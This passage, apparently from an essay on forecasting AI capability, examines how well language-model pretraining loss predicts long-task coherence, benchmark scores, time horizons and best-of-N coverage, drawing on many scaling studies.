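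Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the difference. In their simplified theory, a model derails when it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training tokens the chance of writing such a token falls as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, because a larger body of text always contains new rare words. The theory matches the measurements well, but on only three datasets, and newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones.

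Larger models in these families have lower loss but drift almost as much as smaller ones when they write prose, which counts against the proxy claim. Drift is not quite the same as incoherence, though earlier studies found that text with too much entropy reads as incoherent. A text of 1,024 tokens is also much shorter than the work involved in a research project.

Developers can stop the drift, for example by lowering the temperature or by instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that both raise the loss on human text, because the model gives less probability to many things that people write. A change that makes a model's long texts more coherent can therefore make its loss worse, and it can also reduce coverage, the probability the model gives to good answers. Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off between coherence and loss is avoidable, but the procedure in their proof is too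 slow to use.

### Step accuracy and the length of tasks

If errors compound, then removing a few of them has a large effect on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, take LeCun's formula and solve it for length. A model with accuracy $p$ on each step completes a task with probability $s$ if the task has

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it raises the length a model can manage half the time from 69 steps to 693. Slow progress in loss is therefore compatible with fast progress on long tasks.

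Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones, even though they had barely differed on the first step. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors over 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

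Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of earlier turns, the more errors models made later. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was clean, but a record full of errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation. If so, a lower loss might not help, because someone who has made ten mistakes in a row will probably make another, and a perfect predictor would take that into account.

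The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't add up more than about six numbers at 80% accuracy, while with reasoning GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans.

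### METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures long work more directly. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, whereas Sinha and colleagues had used seven months, based on METR's earlier data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20%.

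In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much longer the model's horizon is. A 50% success rate is also low for most jobs. If errors came at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

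METR plots its horizons against release dates, not loss, and developers of the newer models don't publish their pretraining losses. Sinha and colleagues wrote that scaling laws for agents' horizons still needed study. Loss alone would account poorly for the growth in horizons, as a rough calculation shows. If the rate of fatal errors is proportional to the reducible loss, the horizon is proportional to $1/(L-E)$, like the length of text in the Direct Approach. GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's. By the Chinchilla scaling law, dividing the reducible loss by 61 would take about 400 billion times as much compute with the original constants, or 10 billion times with the refit.

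No developer has anything close to that much compute. Better data and algorithms can lower the loss without more compute, but hardly by enough to close the gap. Either fatal errors became rarer much faster than the reducible loss fell, or most of the growth in task length came from post-training and reasoning. Either way, a forecaster who derived task length from the loss in this way would have been far too pessimistic.

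### What a fixed text can't test

Loss is measured on fixed text, so a model's wrong prediction doesn't change the text that follows, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees next. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its later commands will fail with error messages that an expert doing the same task never saw. If loss were measured on a record of the expert's work instead, predicting that deletion might add only a fraction of a nat to the loss, and the model would make its next predictions from a record in which the file still exists.

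Pretraining text often describes the consequences of people's actions. For example, programmers post their error messages in online forums, and other programmers explain how to fix them, so a model with a very low loss on such text has probably learned many repairs. But Pinsker's inequality extends to agents only if the loss comes from recordings of people who act in the same environment and see its responses. Pretraining text rarely contains such recordings, since finished programs and papers leave out most of the work behind them. A small loss on finished programs therefore doesn't guarantee much about an agent that has to produce one.

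How long an agent can work also depends on its environment. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, which is the most damage one bad action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small in a text editor with an undo button and large in a laboratory with only one sample of an enzyme. The same model, with the same pretraining loss, might therefore work for days in the editor but ruin the laboratory experiment within an hour.

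## How well loss predicts scores on tasks

The averaging that hides a model's trouble with distant text also hides most of its other abilities. A skill affects the loss only in proportion to how often it helps predict a token. To keep things simple, suppose each token depends on exactly one skill. If skill $j$ matters for a fraction $w_j$ of the tokens, and the model's average loss on those tokens is $L_j$, then

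$$L = \sum_j w_j L_j$$

Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit that follows from an addition earlier in the text. A model that can't add spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, so its loss on these tokens is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. A model that adds perfectly has a loss of zero on them. Learning to add therefore lowers the total loss by 0.0023 nats, about 0.1% of Chinchilla's loss, while the score on a test made up of such digits rises from 10% to 100%. Under the refitted Chinchilla scaling law, about 9% more training compute would lower the loss by the same amount. The total loss alone wouldn't show whether a model had just learned to add or had become very slightly better at everything.

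So abilities can appear abruptly even when the loss curve is smooth. A hundred skills of this kind, each learned suddenly at a different scale, would together lower the loss by 0.23 nats in steps too small to see. Gwern thinks real loss curves are smooth because they average hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements.

In an online discussion in 2021, Gwern complained that forecasters who extrapolated loss couldn't say what any given loss would mean. Nobody had been able to predict that a model at 0.80 bits per character on a standard set of newspaper text would be useful when one at 0.90 mostly wasn't. Nor could anyone name the loss at which a model would solve a well-known benchmark, hack computers or support a profitable company. He allowed that a low enough loss would show that a model had reached human level. The forecasts rely on this sufficient threshold, but Gwern considered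 it useless as a warning because it doesn't show what models can do before they reach it.

Another participant replied that researchers do study how loss relates to particular tasks, and that the relationship is often smooth. In a paper on a Google chatbot, for example, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He expected sudden jumps to be the exception, possibly in arithmetic, and found it suspicious that the abilities said to jump were always the ones hard to measure. Several groups have since trained or collected large sets of models to test the relationship.

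### Equal losses and equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curves, so a small model trained on more text and a large model trained on less get about the same scores if their losses are equal. The same was true of 28 further models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on different amounts of text. Finnveden had to assume this in 2020 to infer benchmark scores from loss.

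On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats, after which their scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to law; C-Eval, a Chinese test of the same kind; and the English original and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

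This is the sort of threshold Gwern had asked for, but it was visible only in hindsight. None of the 28 further models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, clearly did better than guessing on those four benchmarks, so someone who had seen only these models would have had no reason to expect scores to rise at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues also conclude that one can't predict every ability by extrapolating from models with higher losses. The 2.2 figure depends on their tokenizer and their mix of English and Chinese text, so one can't compare it with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97.

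Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict scores before training the model. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and fitted a formula for the average error rate over 17 tasks:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate that very poor models approach, and $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how quickly the error rate drops as the loss falls. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training took 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

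| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 80% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 26% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 2.9% |

The average score is much easier to predict than the score on any single task because predictions that are too high offset those that are too low. But this can't fully explain an error as small as 0.05%. If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent, averaging would shrink them only about fourfold, which would leave several percent. Some of the accuracy is therefore probably luck. When Gadre and colleagues left just one model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

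They also chose the 17 tasks from a larger set of 46, keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excludes abilities that appear late, presumably including the ability to do research.

The formula also implies that a perfect predictor could still make mistakes. At the irreducible loss $E$, the error rate is $\epsilon - k e^{-\gamma E}$, which need not be zero. If the formula held all the way down to $E$, the score at zero reducible loss would depend only on the tasks and the training text, and would not necessarily be human-level.

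*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) makes the broadest claim for a tight link between loss and task scores. It studies what developers can do when they run out of new text. Some models were trained on the same text up to 64 times, others on paraphrases written by another language model, and a third group on a single pass through fresh text. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. The average scores of all the models on five benchmarks, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag, fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text.

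Models this small can only guess on harder tests such as GSM8K, so Qin and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers. Those results also fell on one curve. The researchers conclude that loss predicts capability regardless of the training setting, but their settings were less varied than this suggests, because every paraphrase came from a document in the same collection. The experiment shows that models with the same loss perform about equally well whether they were trained on new text or repeated text, but it didn't test training on text about different subjects.

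### Models from different developers

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models that differed in training text, tokenizer and sometimes architecture. The models had 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and came from organizations including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They measured loss in bits per character to make it comparable across models, and used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen.

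The models' loss was measured on web pages for knowledge and common sense, on mostly Python code from GitHub for programming, and on research papers for mathematics. In each area, the correlation between loss and average benchmark score was about −0.95, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It was also roughly linear on most of the 12 individual benchmarks.

This is good evidence for the weak proxy claim, that lower loss goes with more capability. But even with a correlation of −0.95, a typical model misses the fitted line by about 5 points if the models' scores are spread evenly over a range of 60 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 20% with one that scores 70%, but it can put two good models with similar scores in the wrong order.

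The study's design also makes a clean result more likely. Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models because their scores are noisy, so the study can't show flat stretches like the one above a loss of 2.2. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, which was enough for all the benchmarks but excludes long tasks. They also paired each benchmark with text from its own area, so the result doesn't show that a single overall loss predicts scores in every area.

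### When single tasks don't follow the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell again, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

This is a serious problem for forecasting a particular ability, but it doesn't refute the claim that models with equal losses get equal scores. A score can depend entirely on the loss and still be hard to extrapolate. In Du and colleagues' experiment, for example, MMLU scores stay flat and then rise as loss falls, yet models of every size follow the same curve. Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so one would expect no trend on those tasks.

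Some irregularities come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is $\ell$ tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model's average loss on the answer's tokens is $L_a$, its chance of producing the whole answer is about

$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-\ell L_a}$$

If a ten-token answer is scored as correct only when every token is right, the model's chance of scoring is about 0.005% at a loss of 1 nat per token, 0.7% at 0.5 nats and 37% at 0.1 nats. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and others have argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of scoring rules like this one.

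Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 15%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.20 nats instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, but loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next.

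It isn't clear how much of the jumpiness this explains. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with measures that change continuously, such as the probability of the correct option, and the models still didn't improve until their loss reached the threshold. But *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) found smooth improvement in the loss on the correct answer for several multiple-choice benchmarks, including part of MMLU. They had the model continue the question with the answer instead of choosing from a list. Choosing from a list requires a model to match what it knows to one of the options, and it might learn that skill abruptly even if its knowledge grows steadily.

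Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to scale. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through their training on Japanese, English and code. Scores rose in the long run but fluctuated between checkpoints, and the models' answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong. Larger models weren't reliably steadier. In the last fifth of the largest model's training, its multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the average over all task types. Testing each model at only one checkpoint on a single task would therefore show a weak relationship between loss and score even if the underlying relationship were strong.

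### Lower loss and worse results

Noise can't explain every exception. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters slightly toward zero at every training step. They pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on a range of tasks, and compared the results with the losses before fine-tuning.

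One group of models with a billion parameters had the following losses:

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | Lowest scores of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Clearly better |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Clearly better |

The third model's loss is almost 0.1 nats higher than the first's, about 18 times the margin in the Direct Approach's worked example, yet the third model learned the tasks better. All three trained on the same text, so the training data can't explain the difference. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leads a model to store information in a form that later training can use more easily. They also found that a simple linear classifier could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the internal states of models trained with stronger weight decay.

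In the study, lower loss still tended to go with better results, and each group contained at most ten models. The scores also come from fine-tuned models, so they show that base models with equal losses can differ in their ability to learn from further training, but not that they differ in what they can do right after pretraining. The ability to learn from further training matters because developers post-train nearly every model that people use.

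Chemistry provides a clearer example of loss falling while performance on tasks gets worse. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols, then used them to predict 36 properties of molecules. The loss always fell as they increased model size, data or compute, and larger models mostly predicted the properties better. But when they froze a model and trained only a linear predictor on top of it, performance on 26 of the 36 properties tended to get worse as pretraining went on and the loss fell.

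They also tested whether the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises when one nudges the parameters, could predict performance instead. Liu and others (not the Liu who based a forecast on the Turing test) had found that curvature can indicate how well a text model will do on new tasks. If so, two models with the same loss can differ in usefulness. But on the chemical models, curvature didn't reliably predict performance either.

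These results are only weak evidence about large language models. The chemical models were small, and they learned to fill in hidden symbols using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next symbol. The strings they trained on also describe a molecule's structure but leave out the physics that many of its properties depend on. Past some point, a model that predicts the strings better may just be learning details that don't affect the property being tested.

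### What changes when the training text changes

Much of the disagreement disappears when the models being compared learned from the same text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that models with equal losses have equal abilities if their pretraining data is the same. Lourie and colleagues say this holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even the tokenizer. They call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it in their own work, on models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They also say it holds for abilities that are hard to predict, so the 39% figure, from an earlier paper by two of them, doesn't contradict it.

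Schaeffer and Koyejo found weak correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores among models with different tokenizers. This seems to conflict with the part about tokenizers, but those models were all of similar quality. Even if they lie near one curve, they cover only a short piece of it, where noise in the scores can hide the trend. Similarly, in the 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, scores on a set of yes/no questions showed no trend among models with similar losses, but did show one in another collection with a wider range of losses.

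Training on different text can move the whole curve. Here is an invented example with two models, one of which has read much more code than the other:

| | Loss on code | Loss on other text | Average on web text (1% code) | Average on text that is half code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, much code | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.010 | 1.510 |
| Model B, little code | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.010 | 2.005 |

The two models have the same loss on ordinary web text, although model B's loss on code is twice model A's. Model B looks slightly better on text without code, while model A looks far better on text that is half code. A forecaster who used model A to learn which programming tasks a model can do at a loss of 2.01 would be badly wrong about model B.

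Lourie and colleagues found reversals like this in real models. They compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a description. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better on HellaSwag at any given loss, as one would expect if their loss on code was high but irrelevant to the test. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, the choice of text for measuring loss reversed which group appeared to be ahead.

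Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured such shifts systematically. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six bodies of text, from web pages to pure code, plus a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each to check the predictions. For every training text, they fitted a separate curve that gives a model's loss on a task from its loss on the training text:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L - E)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

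$E$ is the irreducible loss on the training text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. $E_{\text{task}}$ is the loss that the best possible model of the training text would still have on the task.

The last term is a problem for a forecast that relies on a small reducible loss, because a model could have no reducible loss left on its training text and still have plenty on the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when models were trained on one body of text and tested on another, the loss they approached was often far above what training on the second would achieve. For example, as models trained on web pages with little or no code got better at predicting web pages, their predictions of code improved less and less.

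On many benchmarks, by contrast, each further reduction in loss helped more than the one before, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ below 1 in the formula. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, reducing $L - E$ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the loss on the task nearly four times as much as reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3. This fits Gwern's idea that the last bits are the deepest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are large or have trained for a long time. When $\kappa$ is below 1, an error in $E$ also changes the predicted task loss most near the floor, where the forecasts place their threshold. Du, Gadre and Huang and their colleagues avoid this problem by relating scores to the total loss, but their results therefore don't show how far a model is from the floor.

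Huang and colleagues' straight line through models with different training data is the hardest result to fit into this account, but it is probably compatible with separate curves for each body of text. Developers of general-purpose models all rely heavily on web text, so the curves for their models may lie close together. Measuring loss on code for programming tests also removes the confusion between model A and model B. Finally, the models differed widely in quality. When scores range over 60 points, shifts of about 5 points from one training text to another would still leave a correlation of −0.95.

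The next table gives the sizes of the models behind each result.

| Study | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 300 million to 32 billion, plus published results for 7 to 65 billion | The same for all models in a comparison |
| Gadre and colleagues | 11 million to 6.9 billion | Three collections, with separate fits |
| Qin and colleagues | 14 to 600 million | One collection, sometimes repeated or paraphrased |
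| Huang and colleagues | 1.3 to 72 billion | Different for each developer |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | 11 million to 6.9 billion | Several collections |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 20 million to 3.3 billion | Six collections, with separate fits |
| Nishida and colleagues | 150 million to 13 billion | The same for all models |
| Han and colleagues | 0.5 to 4 billion | The same for all models in a comparison |
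| Sagawa and Kojima | 60,000 to 204 million | Strings that describe molecules |

None of these models has more than 72 billion parameters, while the model in the Direct Approach's worked example would have about 28,000 times as many. The benchmarks are also mostly short tests with known answers, such as trivia, exam questions and writing small programs. Even if loss predicted these scores perfectly, that wouldn't show what loss a model needs to do research.

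### Forecasts that combine different models

Loss is a fairly reliable predictor of task scores within one family of models trained on the same text. Finnveden's extrapolation started from such a family, the GPT-3 models, but its conclusion was about future models, whose developers would choose different text. If they add more code and scientific papers, scores at a given loss on web text will probably rise, and a curve fitted to older models will underestimate progress. The curve could overestimate progress on a subject if developers run out of good text about it.

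Trend lines through the published perplexities of many models, like the ones Barnett drew in 2021, reflect changes in training data as well as how well the models learned from it, because each point may belong to a different curve. Measuring every model's loss on the same text removes differences between the tests, but not differences in training data. The best remedy is to measure loss on text close to the ability in question, as Huang and colleagues did.

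That requires published losses or access to the models' probabilities, and outsiders often have neither for leading models. Even for Meta's first LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, Du and colleagues had to read the losses off graphs in Meta's paper. They found that most of the points again fell on a single curve for all four model sizes, except early in the training of the largest model. They couldn't repeat the test on the next generation, Llama 2, because its paper has no such graphs. Anyone can measure the loss of a model whose parameters are public, but not of one that only returns text.

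Forecasters therefore often estimate a leading model's loss from its training compute, as Liu did for GPT-4. A loss calculated this way contains no information beyond the compute estimate and the scaling law. If it correlates with benchmark scores, that shows only that compute correlates with them. It also can't show whether better training text has moved the curve.

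## What post-training and reasoning do to the link between loss and capability

Post-training usually makes a model more useful while raising its loss on ordinary text. Take a question that people answer correctly only half the time. A perfect predictor gives the right and the wrong answer a probability of 1/2 each, so its loss is 0.69 nats, and it answers wrongly half the time. Suppose a developer rewards right answers until the model gives one 99% of the time. Its loss on what people write is then

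$$0.5\,(-\ln 0.99) + 0.5\,(-\ln 0.01) \approx 2.31 \text{ nats}$$

The model's accuracy has nearly doubled, but its loss has more than tripled. One such question every 300 tokens would add 0.0054 nats per token to the KL divergence, almost the whole margin in the Direct Approach's worked example. A threshold for reducible loss therefore makes sense only for base models. A base model's loss is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict how capable the model can become after post-training.

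### How post-training changes predictions

Cao and colleagues found this rise in loss while studying drift in long texts. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the versions Alibaba tuned to follow instructions predicted human text worse than the base models did, but were less uncertain when generating their own text. In the largest models, uncertainty fell below their loss on human text, so models that had been too uncertain became overconfident.

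Loss also rose more in the larger Qwen2.5 models, but this pattern didn't hold in other model families. So a forecaster who knows only an assistant's loss can't recover its base model's loss by subtracting a standard correction.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models also predicted text worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to write the kind people prefer. They compared RLHF versions of two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their base models on nine collections of text, ranging from web pages and research papers to news stories published after the models were built. The RLHF versions did worse even on chats with assistants, which resemble what RLHF trains a model to write.

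The RLHF models still had higher loss after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection. They were also worse at ranking the candidates for the next token, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their higher loss.

Li and colleagues think the loss of predictive ability helps models write long, coherent answers. To write one, a model has to anticipate roughly what it will write later, which is easier if it sticks to text it can predict. In text they generated themselves, RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. The RLHF models' answers also followed an implicit outline. Across 100 answers to the same question, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60% of them on average. To predict human documents, a model instead has to leave open every direction a writer might take.

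They suggest that a model of fixed size must trade one ability off against the other. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from two model families and one kind of post-training. Cao and colleagues' proof that a model's long texts can become stable without increasing loss also suggests that at least part of the trade-off is avoidable. But the argument does explain why a rise in loss after post-training doesn't necessarily mean that the abilities people care about have been damaged.

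### Best-of-N sampling

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces. If the base model never produces a correct proof, there is nothing to reward. This suggests judging a base model by whether it produces any good answers when sampled many times.

The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-N sampling. The model writes $N$ answers, and a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, picks the best. If each answer is correct with probability $a$, the chance that at least one is correct is

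$$1 - (1-a)^N$$

With $a = 1\%$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts is right is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 460. A model that is almost always wrong can therefore be quite useful, as long as its chance of being right on each attempt isn't much smaller than $1/N$ and the checker is reliable.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build a theory of pretraining on this idea. They look at whole answers and not single tokens. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the source of the training text gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's probability. The coverage profile is

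$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the source does. A low value is good, despite the name. If people give an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the answer counts as missed if $N$ is 50 but not if $N$ is 1,000.

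Chen and colleagues prove that a low $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well with about $N$ attempts, assuming the training text contains good answers often enough. A model that misses 1% of human answers to a problem could miss a tenth of the correct ones if people are right 10% of the time, and all of them if people are right one time in a thousand. So good coverage of human text guarantees little about discoveries that hardly anyone would write down.

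### Equal divergence, unequal coverage

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over human answers, while the coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of those answers for which $\ln(p/q)$ is at least $\ln N$. The average doesn't determine how much of the distribution lies far out in the tail.

Suppose there are 100 problems, each with exactly one correct solution, which people always write. Model A gives each solution a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. Model B has mastered 90 of the problems but gives each of the other ten solutions a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion.

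| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per solution | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ at $N = 100$ | 0% | 10% |
| Problems solved with 1 attempt | 13.5% | 90% |
| Problems solved with 100 attempts | over 99.99% | 90% |

Models A and B have the same loss, although B is far better with a single attempt and A is better with a hundred. If the solutions are 1,000 tokens long, both models have a reducible loss of 0.002 nats per token on them. That is well below the 0.0055 nats in the worked example, but for a tenth of the problems, model B will practically never find a solution.

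Model A is also the better starting point for reinforcement learning. It earns a reward on about one in seven attempts at each problem, so training has something to reinforce on all of them, whereas Model B earns no reward on the ten hard problems. However, a developer who chose a base model by its single-attempt score would choose B.

### Why the guarantee from loss is so weak

Loss does say something about coverage. Suppose that for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of human answers, the model's probability is at least $N$ times too low. Those answers alone contribute at least $\varepsilon \ln N$ to the average of $\ln(p/q)$. The remaining answers can pull the average down a little, because the model gives some of them too much probability. Allowing for that, Chen and colleagues get

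$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln N - 1}$$

To guarantee a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, one therefore needs roughly

$$N \approx \exp\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

attempts. For a divergence of 2 nats and a failure rate of 10%, that is $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Model A gets there with 16 attempts. The bound is so pessimistic because it has to hold for models like B as well. Model B solves 90% of the problems on the first attempt, but it really does need hundreds of millions of attempts to make much headway on the other ten.

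The bound gets much worse with length because the divergence is for the whole answer and so adds up over tokens. A model that just meets the threshold in the worked example has a divergence of about 31 nats on a paper of 5,600 tokens. For a 10% failure rate, the formula then requires more than $10^{130}$ attempts. Taken literally, it implies that repeated sampling is hopeless for any long piece of work.

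Coverage need not get worse with length, and it can differ greatly from KL divergence. For example, an event that happens once in 10,000 cases may never appear in 1,000 training examples. A model that learned only from frequencies would then give it a probability of zero, so the model's KL divergence would be infinite even though it misses only one case in 10,000.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find a path through a graph of 8, 16 or 24 layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path led to the target. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and a complicated rule determined which one the training data used. The models couldn't learn this rule from the examples they had. If a model guesses evenly at each such choice, these hard graphs add $0.05 \times 4 \ln 2 \approx 0.14$ nats to the average divergence with 8 layers and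 0.42 nats with 24, but at $N = 10$ the model misses the same 5% of graphs in both cases. The trained models' divergence likewise grew in proportion to the number of layers, while their coverage stayed about the same.

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* generalizes this by showing that a model that fits its training text as well as possible gains coverage faster than its divergence falls, with no explicit dependence on the length of the answers. Predicting the next token can therefore prepare a model for long tasks even when its divergence over a whole answer is large. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source of the text exactly, much as the reading of $E$ as an entropy does. It also describes the best possible fit, which actual training only approximates. When Chen and colleagues analyzed the most basic training algorithm on a simplified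 model, coverage did get worse with length until they limited the size of each update. They suspect that Adam, which many developers use, has a similar benefit, but they haven't shown it.

### When lower loss goes with worse results

In another experiment with graphs, coverage deteriorated while the loss was still falling. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data followed one of them. In 90% of the graphs, one rule determined which nodes were on that path, based on whether their numbers were odd or even. The opposite rule applied in the other 10%. Which rule applied depended on a property of half the nodes in the graph, which was too hard for the model to work out at this stage, so it couldn't tell the two kinds of graph apart.

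The researchers first trained the model on an even mix of three kinds of graph, then on the 90/10 mix. During the second stage, the divergence fell steadily, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model stopped using the rarer rule.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model knows both rules but not which one applies, so it divides its probability between two paths:

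| Probability of the common rule's path | KL divergence (nats) | $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ at $N = 10$ | Right path found in 1 attempt | Right path found in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 96.5% |

Moving from the first row to the second halves the loss and improves results when only one answer is wanted, but worsens them when ten can be checked. In the actual experiment, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

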